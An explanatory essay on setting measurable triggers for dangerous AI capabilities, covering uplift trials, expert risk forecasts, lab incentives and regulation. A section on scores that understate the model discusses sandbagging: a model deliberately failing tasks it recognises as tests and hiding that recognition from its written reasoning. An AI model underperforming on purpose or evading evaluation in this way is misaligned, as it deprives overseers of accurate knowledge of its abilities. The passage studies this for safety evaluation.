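Nobody knows how closely the volunteers in an uplift trial resemble the people who might attempt an attack. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices worked in four-hour sessions with supplied materials. A real attacker might have a biology degree, skilled colleagues and several years to work, or less patience than the average volunteer.

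The error can be large if a model helps some kinds of people more than others. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous process, and 10 trained biologists each have a 10% chance. Each group accounts for one expected success. If a model doubles the biologists' chances and does nothing for the novices, the expected total rises from two to three. A trial of novices would correctly find no effect, and a lab that relied on it would miss a 50% increase in risk. The best remedy is to test several kinds of people, as the three-level example did with novices and specialists.

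A trigger can also be tied to the wrong task. A step that stops volunteers may not stop an attacker who can buy the finished material or hire someone to make it. The hardest step can also change. In the earlier illustration, six steps each had a 90% chance of success and the seventh had a 2% chance. Once a model raises the seventh step to 90%, the whole chain succeeds about 48% of the time, and perfecting that step would add only about five percentage points. Raising the other six steps to 99% would bring the total to about 85%, but a trigger based only on the seventh step would not detect that increase. A lab therefore has to recheck periodically which step is hardest.

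Even a well-chosen task is more clearly specified than real work, and Anthropic discounted Mythos 5's results partly because, in its experience, AI systems do worse on real work. That may be correct, but a lab could use the same argument to excuse any result. A lab that expects this gap can set the trigger higher before the trial, for example at 3 instead of 2, and then accept the result.

### From a test score to a chance of harm

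A measure only has to rise and fall with the risk, not match it exactly. But to derive a trigger from an acceptable level of risk, a lab has to know how much more likely the harm becomes when the measure rises. No one has data on this, so researchers ask experts.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used benchmark results to estimate risk at one step of a cyberattack on a large company, creating and installing malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated that a criminal group without a language model had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the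 group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its model could solve. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models available then, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If a lab had set a trigger at a doubling, or 50%, a perfect score on the benchmark would not have shown whether the model had reached it.

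Much of this uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought that the exercises isolate single problems, while real malware work involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements are meaningful. They say more exercises of this kind won't help, and recommend uplift studies instead, because they leave experts less to infer.

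In this small pilot, seven experts gave estimates for every exercise, and the researchers excluded two of them for misinterpreting the question. Some participants felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards. One expert gave a lower chance for the third exercise than for the second because the third seemed more tedious than creative, although it had taken people nearly three times as long.

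*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a language model to simulate experts, which makes it much easier to produce many estimates. The checks on these estimates included testing whether they responded sensibly to changes in the attacker's ability and the target's defences, and comparing their trends with those of human experts. These checks can reveal inconsistent estimates, but not a mistake that the human experts also make.

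In biology, experts have to estimate a much rarer event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, or enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza.

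In the institute's later survey on the 2025 laboratory trial, 77 forecasters and specialists estimated the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if a future trial found that 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

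*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, starts from a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and from significant results in a study of operational risk. It draws on historical cases and expert opinion.

| Supposed result | Event | Estimated chance without it | Estimated chance with it |
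|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves all of Cybench (Murray and colleagues) | Criminal group succeeds at the malware step | 25% | 40% to 65% |
| AI matches top virologists on a test (Forecasting Research Institute) | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Novices five times as successful in a laboratory trial (Parry and colleagues) | Outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
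| Ten points more undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen (*Dual-Use AI Capabilities*) | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Forecasts vary widely around these central estimates. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Two labs that accepted the same amount of risk but believed forecasters at opposite ends of that range would set very different triggers. Estimates can also differ between versions of the same analysis. The full version of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, compared with 0.1% to 0.6% in its published summary.

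The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The median expert in the first survey thought the risk would be slightly higher if AI passed a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, even though the latter is much closer to the harm. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the link between the test and the risk were stable, later forecasters should have started from about 1.5%. The median in the second survey was again 0.3%, though it had different participants and a somewhat broader definition of the event.

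Specialist knowledge didn't make the forecasts much more accurate either. The virologists in the second survey expected 40% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but about 5% did. Experts had therefore expected success on the written test later than it came, and had overestimated how soon models would give practical help in the laboratory.

The best evidence in favour of the measures is that forecasters consistently treat them as relevant. Every group that Parry and colleagues surveyed gave higher risk estimates when asked to suppose that novices were more successful in the laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's real result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their answers also became much closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and agreement doesn't show that their estimates were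 accurate. Surveys like these can help a lab choose what to measure, but they are too imprecise for setting the trigger's threshold.

### Scores that understate the model

A low test score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on ability. In its example, now several model generations old, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt.

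Careful developers also miss simple techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model. But the number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

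The result of an uplift trial depends on how well the participants use the models, and many people in the 2025 trial used them poorly. The result may fairly describe what novices could get from the models that summer, but the same models could give people more help than the trial recorded as they become more practised.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, a lab only has to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do, which is possible in principle if the lab's testers are better at this than the attackers. The lab has some advantages because it can test a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. It loses these advantages if someone steals the weights, and a state may have experts as good as the lab's. A measured trigger is therefore more trustworthy when the attackers are amateurs than when they are governments.

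A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it must recognise that it is being tested. Such recognition already makes other tests harder to interpret. Kaplan acknowledged this about Fable 5.2's good conduct, although it doesn't show that the model hid any ability. OpenAI's decoy test could have the same weakness, since a model may leave a decoy alone because it recognises it as a decoy.

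If testers can identify which tasks a model recognised as tests, they can partly correct for its deliberate failures. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 equally difficult tasks, but recognises 30 of them as tests and fails those deliberately. It solves 56 of the other 70, so it scores 56%, below a trigger set at 60%. If the lab leaves out the 30 recognised tasks, the score is 56 out of 70, or 80%. The correction fails if the model recognises tests without revealing this in its written reasoning.

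Labs can also train a model on correct answers to bring out hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people know the correct answers. It should therefore work better for known weapons than for novel ones, where experts often can't tell which designs are right. Uplift trials on harmless work are less likely to lead a model to hide its ability, because ordinary questions about growing cells contain few signs of a test.

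Warning levels also depend on a model reaching the lower level well before the red line. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can guarantee this. A single advance in training could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together, or a model could gain both between two rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer to cover growth in ability between tests. Anthropic later admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

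This objection is weaker when the warning level and the red line are different levels on the same measure. A model can't make novices five times as successful without making them more than twice as successful. It could still go from no effect to a fivefold effect between two trials, so the amount of warning depends on how often the lab tests.

### Results that go out of date

An accurate measurement can become misleading over time. Tests saturate, trials finish after newer models have appeared, and the comparison group changes. The 2025 trial got a clean comparison by blocking all AI tools for the internet-only group, but using the internet without AI is already unusual. If a later trial let the control group use whatever AI was freely available, the measured uplift would shrink even if the new model was as helpful as before.

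Comparisons with existing tools can hide a steady rise in absolute risk, especially when several companies make them. Suppose ten releases in a row, from different developers, each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10% relative to the models already available. Each developer could truthfully say it had raised the risk by only 10%, but the yearly chance would rise from the median forecast of 0.3% to about 0.78%.

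One response is to report both the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the amount a model adds. Anthropic's Risk Reports do this, according to GovAI. If the company relies partly on the marginal risk in deciding to go ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

A fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models in the CB-2 definition, keeps the comparison from drifting but becomes harder to reproduce, because a volunteer in 2027 may have years of practice with AI and will find AI-written guides across the internet. A lab could instead compare each model with its predecessor and multiply the ratios, but the errors would accumulate. Suppose five trials each find a ratio of 1.3, with a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3.7, with an interval from about 1.5 to 9.2.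 The lab could be confident that the models had become more helpful since the first trial, but not that the help had doubled.

### The lab runs the test and pays for the result

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so he has seen from the inside how if-then commitments affect a company's judgement. His February 2026 post *responsible scaling policy v3*, which gives his own views, describes the pressure that the old thresholds created.

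Two of those thresholds were CBRN-4, for advanced weapons work, and AI R&D-5, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People generally understood the policy to require protection from state-backed attackers for a model at either level. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company almost as severely. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company", and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track.

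Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He is one insider who wanted the policy changed, and his account supports that change. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate how vulnerable his employer's judgements were, and the pressure he describes can affect people acting in good faith.

A measurable trigger would move much of that pressure to the design of the test. A team that wanted a low number could get one without falsifying anything, by choosing a harder stand-in task, allowing less time or giving participants less training with the model. Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable may try to follow its wording instead of its purpose.

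His experience suggests that the size of the consequence matters as much as the wording of the trigger. He thinks the old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal, such as making the models resist attempts to extract help with weapons. This required cooperation across the company, and Anthropic achieved it. His experience favours graded levels, because staff have less reason to argue away a result that requires some extra monitoring than one that might halt the company's research. The highest level could still halt research, so staff would still have a reason to argue away results that reach it.

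A lab that fixes the trigger value before the test can't choose it to suit the result, but rigid rules can make the tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy, and said the delay had improved elicitation. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. As with uplift trials, a lab could allow such changes only before anyone sees the results, and publish each change with its reason.

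Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an external review only if the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams and the published report was significantly redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the authority to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. But independent evaluators can still disagree about what a result means. The two groups of experts in the Cybench study interpreted the same scores differently, even though neither was judging its own product.

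Publishing the data lets other people check the conclusion and apply a different trigger. Companies have good reasons to withhold details of tests that involve weapons, but an uplift trial on harmless tasks is much easier to publish. Hong and colleagues published theirs, so outsiders can calculate which triggers would have fired, which they can't do for the chemical trial of Mythos 5.

### What the law requires

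Current law focuses more on requiring publication than on setting thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they use outside assessors. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require an independent audit. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to GovAI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework and doesn't specify what level of capability counts as dangerous.

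The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it define their own tiers of risk, but they must also submit safety and security reports to the regulator. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

California can fine a company that fails to follow its own framework, so a numerical trigger would be more than a voluntary promise. A court could compare the published value with the result. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because a phrase such as "significantly help" is much harder to breach.

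### Judging the whole risk instead

Anthropic's alternative is to judge the overall risk and publish its reasoning in a Risk Report, which its policy requires every three to six months. Anthropic says these reports explain how a model's capabilities, possible misuse and existing safeguards fit together. Unlike a safety case, a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky prefers this because a company can be more honest when it hasn't attached excessive consequences to certain conclusions.

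An overall judgement can account for safeguards, which a measure of capability leaves out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An uplift trial of the unprotected model would produce the same result in both cases. A report can also include evidence that nobody specified in advance, such as an expert's discovery that a model keeps missing a fatal flaw.

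Writing such a report can change how a company behaves. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's May 2025 report explaining its ASL-3 protections, and found that it showed which parts of the company's case mattered most and where they were weakest. When colleagues later proposed changes to the safeguards, people often pointed out that the next update would have to explain those changes.

Anthropic gives up its advance commitment to pause. GovAI's writers think that a report admitting unacceptable risk while still justifying a release would not cause the same reaction as breaking that commitment. They also doubt that Anthropic would have paused, and on balance prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its earlier promises.

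*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an established risk management process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then analyses the risk and compares it with those criteria. A company that writes a report without such criteria can decide how much risk is acceptable after it knows how much there is.

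Anthropic has already combined the two approaches in one case, using a fairly simple comparison to decide when its staff had to judge a risk. In February 2026, it said that ruling out its lower threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A lab could likewise let an uplift result trigger a risk report, along with a minimum safeguard. The report could justify stronger protection, but the lab could not use it to avoid the minimum.
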